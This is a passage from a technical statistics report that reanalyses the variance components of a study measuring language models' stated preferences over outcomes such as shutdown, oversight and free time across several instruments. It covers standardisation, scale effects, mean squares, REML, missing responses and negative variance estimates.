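That flattening is a problem when the noise comes from the instrument instead of from weak preferences. In the small slab above, the two scores for free time were 9 and 5. Had both been 7, the averages for the three outcomes would still have been 7, 5 and 3, but the slab's standard deviation would have been 1.63 instead of 2. The average standard scores would then have been +1.22, 0 and −1.22 instead of +1, 0 and −1. The noise in the free-time scores therefore shrank the whole profile by 18 per cent.

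A slab's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between outcomes. After standardisation, the true profile has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the reliability. The same preferences therefore appear larger on a less noisy instrument, and analysis of variance counts this difference in size as an interaction.

To see how much, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of the true profile on two instruments, and *r* the correlation between the two versions of it. What the instruments share is the covariance, *r s*₁*s*₂. The average variance is ½(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), and the interaction is whatever the shared part leaves over:

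interaction = ½(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) − *r s*₁*s*₂ = ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂)² + *s*₁*s*₂(1 − *r*).

The term ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂)² is a difference in scale, and it can be positive even when the profiles have exactly the same shape. The term *s*₁*s*₂(1 − *r*) is a difference in shape and disappears when the correlation is perfect. (The whole expression is half of Cronbach and Gleser's centred distance, divided by the number of outcomes.)

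Suppose two instruments' scores are standardized to unit variance, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and their true scores correlate perfectly. The true scores then have standard deviations of 0.949 and 0.707. The interaction variance is half the squared difference between these, ½ × 0.242², or about 0.029, and the shared variance is 0.671. So about 4 per cent of the real variation looks like disagreement, even though the two instruments order the outcomes identically.

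The distortion can be worse when noise differs between models. Suppose models A and B have the same preferences on both instruments, and every slab has a reliability of 0.9 except B's slab on instrument 2, which has 0.5. The analysis then finds a three-way component of about 0.015 and, sampling error aside, a preference signal of zero. Instrument dependence is 1, the highest possible value, although the models do not differ and the instruments do not disagree (calculated here for this invented case). When there is no real difference between the models, a small artifact is enough to determine the ratio.

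### Scale differences and re-ranking

Plant and animal breeders have worked on this problem for decades. They test the same genetic lines in several environments to see whether the lines respond differently, which they call genotype-by-environment interaction. The formula above comes from Robertson (1959). *Gene-by-Temperature Interactions and Candidate Plasticity Genes for Morphological Traits in Drosophila melanogaster* gives it for lines of flies raised at 17 and 25°C, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spread among lines at each temperature and *r* is the genetic correlation between temperatures. Ding, Tier and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-environment trial analysis for Pinus radiata*, credit Robertson with first splitting the interaction this way and Muir and colleagues (1992) with methods for doing so.

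Breeders separate scale differences from re-ranking because the two call for different decisions. Iowa State University's *G x E* (2021), a teaching text, describes an interaction in which one genotype is better in both environments and only the variability among genotypes changes. In that case, a farmer should plant the same seed in either place. With re-ranking, the best seed in one place may not be the best in the other. For language models, a scale difference doesn't change the claim that a model prefers free time to shutdown, but re-ranking may overturn it.

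Scale and noise can account for much of a measured interaction. Ding and colleagues analysed the stem diameters of pines in five trials. When they assumed the same error variance in every trial, the interaction variance was 53.7, about twice the variance between tree families. It fell to 37.4 when they let each trial have its own error variance, and to 33.4 when they also allowed for spatial variation within trials. A large interaction remained, but the two changes together reduced its variance by about 38 per cent (calculated here).

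*Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis* (Waters, van der Werf and colleagues, 2023) found a bigger effect in barley yields from 15 locations. A common measure of a variety's stability is the slope of its yield against the quality of the environment. Across varieties, this slope correlated at only 0.24 to 0.26 with a measure of stability based on re-ranking alone. Removing the part of the slope due to scale raised the correlation to between 0.80 and 0.85.

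Scale differences alone probably don't explain Hung's instrument dependence of 0.876. If noise depended only on the instrument and two instruments agreed perfectly on shape, a ratio that high would require the profile to be 16 times as wide on one instrument as on the other. Even if one instrument were noiseless, the other would need a reliability below 0.004. If noise also varied by model, but all five models shared one ordering and every slab had a reliability between 0.5 and 0.9, the three-way component could not exceed about 0.023, whereas Hung's is 0.196. Both calculations are this report's own. The null floor also allows for part of the problem, because it comes from simulated data with unequally precise instruments.

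These bounds assume that no slab is much noisier than the rest, and Hung does not publish reliabilities for single slabs. Anyone with the raw responses could estimate them, and could also test whether the three-way component comes from differences in scale. *Genomic selection strategies to overcome genotype by environment interactions*, on fish and shellfish farming, shows that when the variance differs between two environments, a line's average genetic effect and its interaction effect are correlated. If Hung's three-way component were mostly scale, a model's unusual likes and dislikes on a less noisy instrument would follow the same pattern as its average ones but be larger.

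### Slabs with little or no spread

Standardising fails when every score in a slab is the same, because each score then equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened with Claude, whose scores on the exchange-rate instrument were all zero, and Hung gives this as the reason the main analysis excludes Claude.

One could instead set every standard score in such a slab to zero. That would treat Claude as indifferent among all 15 outcomes, which may be wrong if answering zero was a way of declining to name a price. If one instrument gave a flat profile and another a perfectly reliable one, the two would also appear to disagree completely, because *s*₁ would be 0 and *s*₂ would be 1, making the interaction ½ and the shared part 0. Hung suggests changing the instrument to ask for an answer within stated bounds, which might produce some variation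 to analyse.

A slab that is almost flat is harder to notice, because the formula still returns a number. Suppose 72 of the 75 scores are identical and the other three are higher by the same amount. The formula turns the three into +4.9 and the rest into −0.2, whether the original difference was a tenth of a unit or ten units. Three stray answers can then determine an outcome's whole position in the profile. Gemini gave exactly zero in 96 per cent of its exchange-rate answers and stayed in the main analysis. Its slab alone can't account for the main result, since the estimate never fell below 0.784 whichever model was left out, but I wouldn't read much into Gemini's profile on that instrument.

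### Other ways to scale the scores

Other methods keep some of what Hung's method discards, and each has its own price.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses or needs | A flat slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-slab standardising | Shape | Elevation and scatter; noise shrinks profiles | Undefined |
| Standardising per instrument, across all models | Differences between models in elevation and scatter | The instrument's own mean and spread | Stays flat, at its own level |
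| Ranks within a slab | Order | Distances between outcomes | All outcomes tied |
| Dividing by the noise-free standard deviation | Shape, at the same size in every slab | Enlarges the noise in noisy slabs | Undefined |
| Joint latent-variable model | Scale, signal and noise as separate estimates | Many more language models | Carries no information about order |
| Multivariate generalisability theory | Each instrument's own units and variances | Generalisation to new instruments | Zero variance, no correlation |

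Standardising per instrument means subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation, both computed across all the models. It is the easiest check to run on Hung's data. It removes only the instrument effect by construction, so one could still ask whether some models accept more than others on the ramps. The difference between P and R would also remain, and would count towards the preference signal if it persisted across instruments. Counting it is right if the claim concerns strength of preference, but misleading if it concerns order alone. A model with very widely scattered scores would also influence the results disproportionately.

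Ranks don't depend on the units, and a few extreme log rates have little effect on them. But neighbouring outcomes are one rank apart whether their utilities are almost equal or very different, and a ramp with only a handful of possible scores produces many ties. Ranks also don't remove the noise problem. If the researcher ranks each replicate separately, an outcome that truly belongs at the top will sometimes rank lower, so its average rank moves towards the middle, and it moves further on a noisier instrument.

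Dividing by the noise-free standard deviation addresses that problem directly. The researcher takes the variance of the outcome averages, subtracts the part that replicate noise would produce, and divides the scores by the square root of what is left. Two slabs with the same true profile then keep the same profile after scaling. But the analysis has a single residual term for all slabs, although the noise variance is as large as the signal variance in a slab with a reliability of 0.5 and only a ninth as large in one with a reliability of 0.9. With 15 outcomes and five replicates, the estimate of the noise-free variance is also rough, and for a nearly indifferent model it can be close to zero or negative. Waters and colleagues made a similar correction by dividing by the genetic standard deviation, which raised their correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

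A latent-variable model estimates the scale along with everything else. Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models*, compared what people reported about their jobs in a survey with what a German government register recorded. In its usual form their equation, for trait *t* and method *m*, is

*y*(*t*,*m*) = τ + λη(*t*) + γξ(*m*) + ε.

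For language models, η would be a model's preference for an outcome and ξ its general tendency on an instrument. The constant τ accounts for the average score, ε is noise, and the loadings λ and γ measure how strongly the score responds to the preference and to the tendency. An instrument with large units gets a large λ. Oberski and colleagues also extend the equation to categories and other non-normal data, so in principle one could analyse the models' letter and digit answers directly.

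Hung has only eight language models, which is too few to estimate a separate set of loadings for each of the 75 combinations of outcome and instrument. That would require about 300 parameters (calculated here), not counting the correlations between outcomes. One preference loading per instrument would be more realistic. Oberski and colleagues also assume that the method tendencies are independent of one another, which is hard to believe of forced choice and self-prediction.

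Multivariate generalisability theory doesn't need a common scale, because it gives each fixed category its own variance components and estimates the covariances between categories. *A Multivariate Generalizability Theory Approach to College Students' Evaluation of Teaching* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2018) applied it to students' ratings of 19 teachers in five areas. At the end of the first semester, the variance between teachers was 0.130 for teaching methods and 0.094 for content, with a covariance of 0.105. The correlation between the two areas is 0.95 once rating noise is removed. Robertson's formula splits the interaction of 0.0074 into 0.0015 for differences in scale and 0.0059 for differences in shape (calculated here from the published components), so scale accounts for about a fifth of it.

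The same calculation, with instruments as the categories, would separate differences in scale from re-ranking for every pair of Hung's instruments, without standardising the scores first. The estimates would be imprecise because there are so few language models. The calculation would also treat the instruments as fixed, so its results couldn't be used to project what a larger number of instruments would achieve.

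## From mean squares to variance components

After standardisation, the main analysis has 1,875 comparable scores from five models (GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek), five instruments, 15 outcomes and five replicates. To find where the variation comes from, the analyst writes each score as a sum of effects and estimates the variance of each kind of effect.

### The full equation

The earlier equation for *d*, the difference between two outcomes, had two main effects and one interaction. With the outcome as a third factor, there are three main effects, three interactions between pairs of factors and one interaction between all three. The score of model *m* on instrument *i* for outcome *o* in replicate *r* is

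*x*(*m*,*i*,*o*,*r*) = μ + ν(*m*) + ν(*i*) + ν(*o*) + ν(*mi*) + ν(*mo*) + ν(*io*) + ν(*mio*) + ν(*r*),

where μ is the grand mean and every ν is an effect that averages zero. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the same equation for benchmarks in which one language model grades another, with graded systems, test items and judges as the three factors.

Suppose GPT scores +1.4 for free time on the verbal ramp (an invented figure). Standardising sets the grand mean and the effects of model, instrument and their combination to zero. Of the 1.4, 0.5 might come from free time's high scores across models and instruments, and 0.4 from the verbal ramp raising its score for every model. Another 0.1 might come from GPT scoring free time higher than other models do on every instrument, and 0.3 from an extra increase specific to GPT on the verbal ramp. The last 0.1 is noise and would differ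 in the next replicate.

The analyst can't read these effects off a single score, but can estimate the variance of each set, such as the 75 model-by-outcome effects or the 375 three-way effects. This variance is called the variance component. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of Variance*, describes the whole method as sorting effects into batches and estimating one variance for each batch.

### What a mean square contains

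To estimate the preference signal, the analyst averages the 25 scores (five instruments times five replicates) for each combination of model and outcome. The analyst then subtracts the model's overall average and the outcome's overall average from each of these averages and adds back the grand mean. For GPT and free time, the remainder shows how much more GPT likes free time than one would expect from its other scores and the other models' scores.

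The sum of squares is the total of the 75 squared remainders, multiplied by 25 because each remainder stands for 25 scores. The mean square is the sum of squares divided by the degrees of freedom. In Gelman's account, the degrees of freedom are the number of effects minus the number of constraints on them. The 75 remainders must add up to zero for each model and for each outcome, so only (5 − 1) × (15 − 1) = 56 of them can vary freely.

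This mean square is larger than the preference signal alone would make it. Each average covers only five instruments, so the three-way effects don't cancel out completely, and a fifth of their variance remains. A twenty-fifth of the replicate variance remains too. Writing V for a variance component and V(*e*) for the replicate noise, the expected variance of the remainders is

V(*mo*) + V(*mio*)/5 + V(*e*)/25.

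Multiplying by 25 gives the expected mean square, 25V(*mo*) + 5V(*mio*) + V(*e*). It doesn't include the instrument-by-outcome effects because they shift every model's score for an outcome equally, so subtracting the outcome's average removes them.

The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table. Each component's multiplier is the number of scores that share one of its effects.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
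|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 25V(*mo*) + 75V(*mi*) + 375V(*m*) |
| Instrument | 4 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 25V(*io*) + 75V(*mi*) + 375V(*i*) |
| Outcome | 14 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 25V(*mo*) + 25V(*io*) + 125V(*o*) |
| Model by instrument | 16 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 75V(*mi*) |
| Model by outcome | 56 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 25V(*mo*) |
| Instrument by outcome | 56 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) + 25V(*io*) |
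| Three-way | 224 | V(*e*) + 5V(*mio*) |
| Replicates | 1,500 | V(*e*) |

### Solving for the components

Hung publishes the variance components but not the mean squares. The formulas above give the mean squares from the components, and multiplying each mean square by its degrees of freedom gives the sum of squares. The published components are rounded, so the values calculated here are approximate.

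| Source | Sum of squares | Mean square | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 467 | 33.35 | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome (preference signal) | 112 | 2.01 | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 511 | 9.12 | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Three-way | 293 | 1.31 | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Replicates | 492 | 0.33 | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The sums of squares add up to 1,875, as they must after standardising. This supports the assumption that Hung used these formulas, since different multipliers would generally have given a different total.

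An analyst with the raw data works in the other direction, from the bottom of the table upwards. The replicate mean square is itself the estimate of V(*e*), 0.328. The three-way mean square contains V(*e*) plus five times V(*mio*), so

V(*mio*) = (1.309 − 0.328)/5 = 0.196.

The model-by-outcome mean square contains everything in the three-way mean square plus 25V(*mo*), so

V(*mo*) = (2.007 − 1.309)/25 = 0.028.

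In the same way, V(*io*) = (9.119 − 1.309)/25 = 0.312. For V(*o*), the analyst subtracts the model-by-outcome and instrument-by-outcome mean squares from the outcome mean square. This removes the three-way mean square twice, so the analyst adds it back once: (33.354 − 2.007 − 9.119 + 1.309)/125 = 0.188. Standardising makes the mean squares in the remaining three rows zero, and solving for their variance components gives small negative numbers.

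The components add up to 1.053, although each slab has a variance of 1. Within each slab, the analyst measures the 15 outcomes from their own mean, which removes on average a fifteenth of the variance between outcomes. The components estimate the variance before that loss.

The estimate of the preference signal depends on the difference between two fairly close mean squares, 2.01 and 1.31. If the true signal were zero, a ratio this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time, so there is probably some signal, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.016, more than half its value. The three-way component is estimated more precisely relative to its size, at 0.196 with a standard error of about 0.025 (both standard errors are calculated here, assuming normally distributed effects). Anand had a similar problem with 42 graded systems. The interval for the variance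 between systems was wider than the estimate despite 350,000 judgments, because collecting more judgments does not increase the number of systems.

### What the components mean

The outcome component is the part of the ordering that all models and instruments share. If every model puts free time above deletion however the researcher asks, that difference contributes to the outcome component. We can learn something about language models in general from this component, but not how they differ from one another.

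The instrument-by-outcome component is the largest apart from replicate noise. It reflects outcomes that rank higher on one instrument than on another for all models. For example, if shutdown looks acceptable on the ramps but unacceptable in forced choice whichever model answers, that difference is part of this component. The component doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it affects any claim that models as a group prefer one thing to another.

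A model's unusual liking for free time counts towards the preference signal if it appears on every instrument, and towards the three-way component if it appears only on some.

The replicate component includes imprecision in the scores as well as the language model's own randomness. A utility fitted to 30 comparisons is imprecise, and a score with only a few possible values jumps from one to another when a single answer changes. A better scoring rule could therefore reduce this component without any change in the model.

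The components also determine how closely two scores for the same outcome should agree. Shared effects make the scores similar, so the expected correlation is the sum of those effects' variances divided by 1.053 (calculated here).

| What the two scores have in common besides the outcome | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instrument | 0.725 | 0.69 |
| Instrument only | 0.501 | 0.48 |
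| Model only | 0.216 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.188 | 0.18 |

Kimi's scores for the 15 outcomes on the numerical ramp therefore predict GPT's scores on the same ramp better than GPT's own forced-choice scores do. When the instruments differ, scores from the same model correlate only slightly more than scores from different models (0.21 versus 0.18).

Averaging over instruments and replicates removes much of the variation and makes the models look alike. Given the variance components, two models' averaged profiles should correlate at about 0.76. The correlations that Hung publishes separately average 0.77 across the ten pairs among the five models, close to the expected value (both figures are calculated here).

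The equation assumes that the effects are independent, but forced choice and self-prediction use almost the same question, which may account for part of the small preference signal. That signal is estimated as the average covariance over all ten pairs of instruments, where covariance measures how far two instruments agree about the differences between models. If forced choice and self-prediction agreed perfectly about those differences, and varied as much between models as the average instrument does, that pair alone would contribute 0.022 of the estimated 0.028 (calculated here). Hung reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two instruments, but only for profiles averaged over models, so they may agree less about the differences between models.

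### Why a study needs replicates

With one replicate per combination, the last row of the table has no degrees of freedom. The three-way mean square then estimates V(*mio*) + V(*e*), and the analyst cannot use any other row to separate the two. Anand gives this as the reason for running every judgment three times.

In Hung's data the sum is 0.524. An analyst with one replicate could attribute all of it to the instruments, which would make instrument dependence 0.95, or all of it to noise, which would make instrument dependence zero (calculated here). The analyst could still estimate the preference signal by subtracting the combined mean square. So without replicates, an analyst can estimate how much of a preference persists across instruments, but can't tell whether the rest changes with the instrument or at random.

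Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) faced this limit in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. They asked seven language models to score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, with one score per model and transcript on each measure. On average, 34.4 per cent of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33.4 per cent came from some models scoring higher than others overall. They describe the remaining 32.2 per cent as a mixture of noise and systematic differences in how models read particular texts.

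They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this setting hides the model's uncertainty but does not separate the systematic part from the noise. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, even if another was almost as probable. Messing's equation has separate error terms for differences that persist when the researcher repeats a call and for differences that do not.

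The replicates also have to be real repetitions. When Anand first ran the study, the service that passed questions to the models stored and reused answers. As a result, 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgments matched the originals character for character, and the replicate variance came out as zero. Anand noticed only because every response carried an identifier. Hung also sent all calls through one service, but reuse on that scale can't have happened there, because the temperature was 1 and the replicate component is the largest of all.

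### What the models returned

Hung sorted every response before scoring it. The table gives the results for the 1,425 scored calls to each model, with the number of scores lost out of 375 (calculated here from published percentages). The first row gives the range across the five models that lost no scores. A response is malformed if Hung's program could not extract an answer from it. Truncated responses reached the maximum length, and they are also counted in another column because they can still contain an answer.

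| Model | Valid | Refusal | Deflection or hedge | Malformed | Error | Truncated | Scores lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.8% | 0 |
| Llama | 91.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Claude | 63.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 39 |
| Hermes | 37.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 54.3% | 5.8% | 32.4% | 114 |

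Of the 3,000 scores, 158 (5.3 per cent) are missing. This understates how much data is missing, because most scores use several calls and can still be computed when some of them fail. Hermes gave no valid answer to 63 per cent of its calls, but only 30 per cent of its scores are missing, so many of its remaining scores must be based on fewer answers than Hung intended.

Hermes failed mostly because it hit the length limit on about a third of its calls, while no other model did so on more than 0.8 per cent. Hung had tried to prevent this by leaving extended reasoning on, because in a small test Hermes hit the limit on four of seven calls with reasoning off and never with it on. Gemini also could not run without reasoning. Seven calls were too few to predict what happened in the main run.

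Hung decided in advance not to read answers from the first line of truncated responses, because those in the pilot had gone off task instead of just stopping early. Hung tried it anyway as a check. The same five models remained complete, and instrument dependence moved only from 0.876 to 0.879.

Claude's losses look different because it produced about nine in ten of the study's refusals. The exchange-rate instrument drew refusals on 8.6 per cent of its calls, and the other models refused too rarely to account for many of them, so Claude must have refused more than half of its 300 exchange-rate calls (both estimates are calculated here from rounded percentages). Every scorable rate it gave was zero. Across all models, the verbal ramp got valid answers on 92.3 per cent of calls, against 71.9 per cent for the exchange-rate instrument. Hung concludes that a refusal rate is a property of the model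 and instrument together, so Claude's refusals on one instrument are weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

### Why mean squares need complete data

The multipliers in the expected mean squares assume that every average covers the same instruments and the same number of replicates. Suppose free time scores +1 on instrument 1 and −1 on instrument 2 for every model. A model with scores on both instruments averages zero, while a model that answered only on instrument 1 averages +1. The second model seems to like free time more, even though the two responded identically on instrument 1, because the preference signal now includes an effect of the instrument.

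Hung's program therefore accepts only complete data. Following a rule fixed before the run, Hung used the largest complete subset that kept every instrument and outcome, and so dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama. Claude would have been excluded even if its 39 missing scores had been available, because its exchange rates were constant.

Hung discarded 967 usable scores, about a third of those collected, because 158 others were missing. Hung excluded Llama because five of its 375 scores were missing (calculated here).

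The subset also no longer separates origin from openness, as the full roster did. Of the five remaining models, the two Western ones are closed and the three Chinese ones are open, so any difference between the groups could come from either feature. The subset also excludes the only pair with shared base weights and Claude, the only model on the roster that Anthropic's commitments cover.

The missing models, Claude, Hermes and Llama, also seem to differ more from the rest. Averaged over instruments, the profiles of the five retained models correlate at 0.77, while pairs that include a missing model correlate at only 0.33 on average (calculated here from Hung's published correlations). Including the missing models would increase the preference signal and lower the instrument dependence if they have distinctive preferences that persist across instruments, but not if they only answered more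 erratically. Hermes gave so few valid answers that erratic answering probably explains at least part of its difference. Hung's check of leaving out one model at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because it starts from the five retained models, which answered almost everything.

So the finding applies to models that answer nearly every question on every instrument. Hung likewise describes every estimate as conditional on removing the three models.

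### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is another way to estimate variance components, and it does not need complete data. It finds the component values that make the observed scores most probable. However, it tends to underestimate variances, which a sample of two scores is enough to show.

Suppose the scores are 4 and 8. Their mean is 6, each lies 2 away from it, and the average squared distance is 4. This is the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance, and it is too low on average, because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, uses only comparisons that don't depend on the mean. With two scores, the only such comparison is their difference, which is 4. The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score, so the REML estimate is 4²/2 = 8. In general, maximum likelihood divides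 the sum of the squared distances by *n* and REML divides it by *n* − 1, as lecture notes from Michigan State University (2017) show.

Restricted maximum likelihood removes the mean from the data before calculating the likelihood, so that only the variance components remain to be estimated (*Maximum likelihood degree of variance component models*, 2011). The same principle applies in larger designs. The method is often credited to Patterson and Thompson in the early 1970s, although Thompson had worked it out for balanced designs by 1962 (*Restricted maximum likelihood estimation in generalized linear mixed models*, 2024).

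For Hung's data, a computer would try different values for the variance components. Each set of values implies how similar any two scores should be, as in the table of correlations above, and the computer would keep the set that fits the scores best. The calculation leaves out missing scores and uses the rest, so Llama could contribute its 370 scores and Claude could contribute its scores on the other four instruments.

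On balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares if none of those estimates is negative (Iowa State University slides, 2012). Boustanifar and Mansouri's design is nearly complete, so they rely on this result and report estimates calculated from mean squares as REML estimates.

Hung's data do not quite meet the condition, because standardising makes three estimates negative. REML can't return negative variances, so it would set these to zero and adjust the rest. The preference signal would fall from 0.0279 to about 0.0260 and the three-way component from 0.196 to 0.179, so instrument dependence would be 0.873 instead of 0.876. Giving each slab its own fixed mean would avoid the adjustment, and the two methods would then agree exactly (calculated here).

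Mean squares give unbiased estimates whether or not the data are normally distributed, but they require nearly equal numbers of observations, according to *Variance-Component Estimation with Complex Pedigrees* (1998), a genetics textbook chapter. Statisticians have extended the method to unbalanced data, but there it has no optimal property beyond being unbiased, according to *An overview of variance component estimation*. Anand used mean squares on a complete block because the formulas are quick and the study had to repeat the analysis hundreds of times, but granted that REML is better for a single definitive analysis. Messing used REML throughout.

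The tutorial *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) expects REML to be more robust than mean squares with unbalanced data, but notes that REML has to assume normally distributed effects. Some of Hung's scores clearly violate this assumption. A switch point can take only a few values, and Gemini's exchange rates are nearly all zero. Even so, a REML analysis of all usable scores would be worth reporting next to the complete-case result. If the two results agreed, the loss of Llama, at least, would matter little.

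### Answers that were never given

Whether REML gives sound estimates depends on why the scores are missing. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the scores and to everything else in the study. Hung's data clearly don't meet this condition, since three models account for all the gaps. A weaker condition, missing at random, allows the gaps to depend on what the researcher observed, such as the model and the instrument. REML can still give sound estimates under this weaker condition, but not if the gaps depend on the answers the researcher never saw.

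Hermes may meet the weaker condition. If it rambles on some prompt formats whatever it prefers, its remaining answers are a fair guide to the missing ones. Claude is harder to judge because whether it declines may depend on what it would have answered. Suppose a model would put a log rate of −3 on weight deletion three times out of five and 0 the other two times, but declines whenever the rate would be −3. The researcher sees only the two zeros, so the model looks consistently indifferent, although its average over all five answers would have been −1.8. A researcher using REML would treat the two zeros as typical, and one using mean squares would either do the same or exclude the model.

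The gaps cluster in three models, which shows that the answers are not missing completely at random. Hung makes the stronger claim that they are not missing at random, but the answers Claude did give can't show whether it declined because of what it would have said or because it declines to put a rate on anything of this kind. It may not have had a rate in mind.

Filling the gaps with a chosen value can distort the variance estimates further. In one of Messing's analyses, language models answered multiple-choice questions with several versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded that version, and wording then accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated accuracy. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 per cent. If Hung had scored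 every refusal as zero, the result could likewise have reflected that decision more than any preference.

Answers of zero also need careful handling. In the earnings-call study, two of the seven models gave a political-risk score of exactly zero to more than 99 per cent of transcripts. They were following an instruction to return zero when a text made no explicit reference to political risk, but the other five found some risk in 12 to 42 per cent of the same transcripts. Because Boustanifar and Mansouri analysed each measure separately, they excluded the two models from this measure and kept them for the other 12. But the zeros were answers, and excluding them removed a real disagreement about what counts as political risk. The same may be true of Claude's zeros.

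A researcher can treat refusals as results by counting how often each model refuses for each outcome on each instrument. Hung's classification already provides most of the information needed. If Claude refused to give a rate for deletion far more often than for repetitive work, that difference would be informative even without a rate. A researcher could also replace the missing values with the highest plausible values, then with the lowest, and report how much the variance components change.

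Hung proposes raising the length limit in future runs, which would probably recover many of Hermes's answers. Hung also suggests a bounded exchange-rate question, but Claude could still refuse to answer it.

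## What a negative variance estimate means and what to do with it

Hung's estimates of the variance between models were negative for four of the 15 outcomes, and Hung says that they were set to zero. The three components that Hung lists as zero by construction in the main analysis are also slightly negative if one calculates them from the mean squares. An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a variance is an average of squares and can't be, because the analyst gets the estimate by subtracting one mean square from another.

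Course notes from Iowa State University show how this happens with barley plants grown in containers. The researcher wants to know how much the containers differ, using averages that each cover two containers of three plants each. Even if all the containers were identical, the averages would differ because the plants do. If the variance between plants is 2.00, averages of six plants should have a variance of 2.00/6 = 0.33 from the plants alone. If the averages have a variance of only 0.20, the part left for the containers is 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13. Since each average covers two containers, this is half the estimated container variance, which is therefore −0.27.

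The averages were closer together than one would expect from the differences between plants. Similarly, the estimate of the preference signal is negative whenever the model-by-outcome mean square is smaller than the three-way mean square.

### Where negative estimates come from

A negative estimate is often due to chance. If the containers differ only slightly, their averages will sometimes be unusually close together, and the analyst then subtracts too much and gets a number below zero. Bridge (2024), in *Negative variance components and intercept slope correlations greater than one in magnitude*, expects this when there are few groups and the true variance is small but positive. Shavelson and Webb cite two simulation studies that produced many negative estimates, especially when a facet had few levels, such as five. Hung's main analysis has five models and five instruments. A larger sample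 may solve the problem, according to the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025).

A negative estimate can also be correct if we read the component as a covariance instead of a variance. The preference signal is the covariance between two instruments, averaged over all pairs. In the reversing case from the first section (+2 and −2 for model A, −2 and +2 for model B), the covariance is −8, and the mean squares give the same figure, (0 − 16)/2 = −8. The negative sign means that a model leaning towards an outcome on one instrument leans away from it on the other. Replacing the estimate with zero would suggest that the two instruments are unrelated. Having more instruments limits how negative the average can be, because they can't all oppose one another. With five instruments whose scores have equal variances, the average correlation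 can't fall below −0.25.

Negative variance components occur naturally in genetics. In *Negative estimates of variance component* (2010), a mailing-list discussion, Jerome Goudet describes a population in which individuals avoid mating with relatives. Two genes from different individuals are then more alike than two genes from the same individual, so the component for individuals is negative. John Nelder discussed negative components in *The interpretation of negative components of variance* (1954), and in *A Reformulation of Linear Models* (1977) he complained that statisticians still had no adequate notation for them. In *Randomization-Based Models for Multitiered Experiments* (2018), Bailey and Brien treat a component as excess covariance, the extra covariance two measurements have because they belong to the same group. Under this definition a component can be negative, although the expected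 mean squares cannot.

SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates* (1999), a page from a software manual, lists outliers and an unsuitable statistical model among the causes of negative estimates. Suppose model A scores 1 in all five replicates and model B scores 0 in all five. The estimated variance between the models is 0.5. If B's last score is 5 instead of 0, perhaps because a program misread the answer, both models average 1. The variance between the averages is now zero, the replicate variance is 2.5, and the estimate is (0 − 2.5)/5 = −0.5.

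Hung's three zeros in the main analysis come from the standardising, which fixes every slab mean at zero. If a slab's 15 three-way effects and 75 noise terms were independent draws, their averages would miss zero slightly. The slab means would then have a variance of

V(*mio*)/15 + V(*e*)/75 = 0.0131 + 0.0044 = 0.0175,

even if models and instruments had no joint effect on the overall level of the scores. Because the slab means don't vary at all, the model-by-instrument estimate is −0.0175. The model estimate comes out at minus one-fifteenth of the preference signal, or −0.0019, and the instrument estimate at minus one-fifteenth of the instrument-by-outcome component, or −0.0208 (all calculated here from rounded published values). More models or replicates would not make these estimates positive, and their signs tell us nothing about the models.

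### Fifteen outcomes, one at a time

Standardising does not cause the other four zeros. Hung also analysed each outcome separately, with models and instruments as the two factors. Standardising fixes a slab's mean over all outcomes at zero, but not its score for any one outcome, so the models can still differ. In this analysis, the model component measures the differences between models on a single outcome that are consistent across instruments. The coefficient in the table is the share of variance in a model's average score, over five instruments and five replicates, that comes from these differences. The 95 per cent intervals were calculated for this report.

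| Outcome | Model | Model by instrument | Coefficient | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 | 0.60–0.99 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 | 0.14–0.97 |
| Successor properties | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 | 0.05–0.97 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 | 0–0.96 |
| Repetitive work | 0.038 | 0.157 | 0.460 | 0–0.94 |
| Free time | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.382 | 0–0.93 |
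| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 | 0–0.92 |
| Which aspect of itself to preserve | 0.028 | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0–0.92 |
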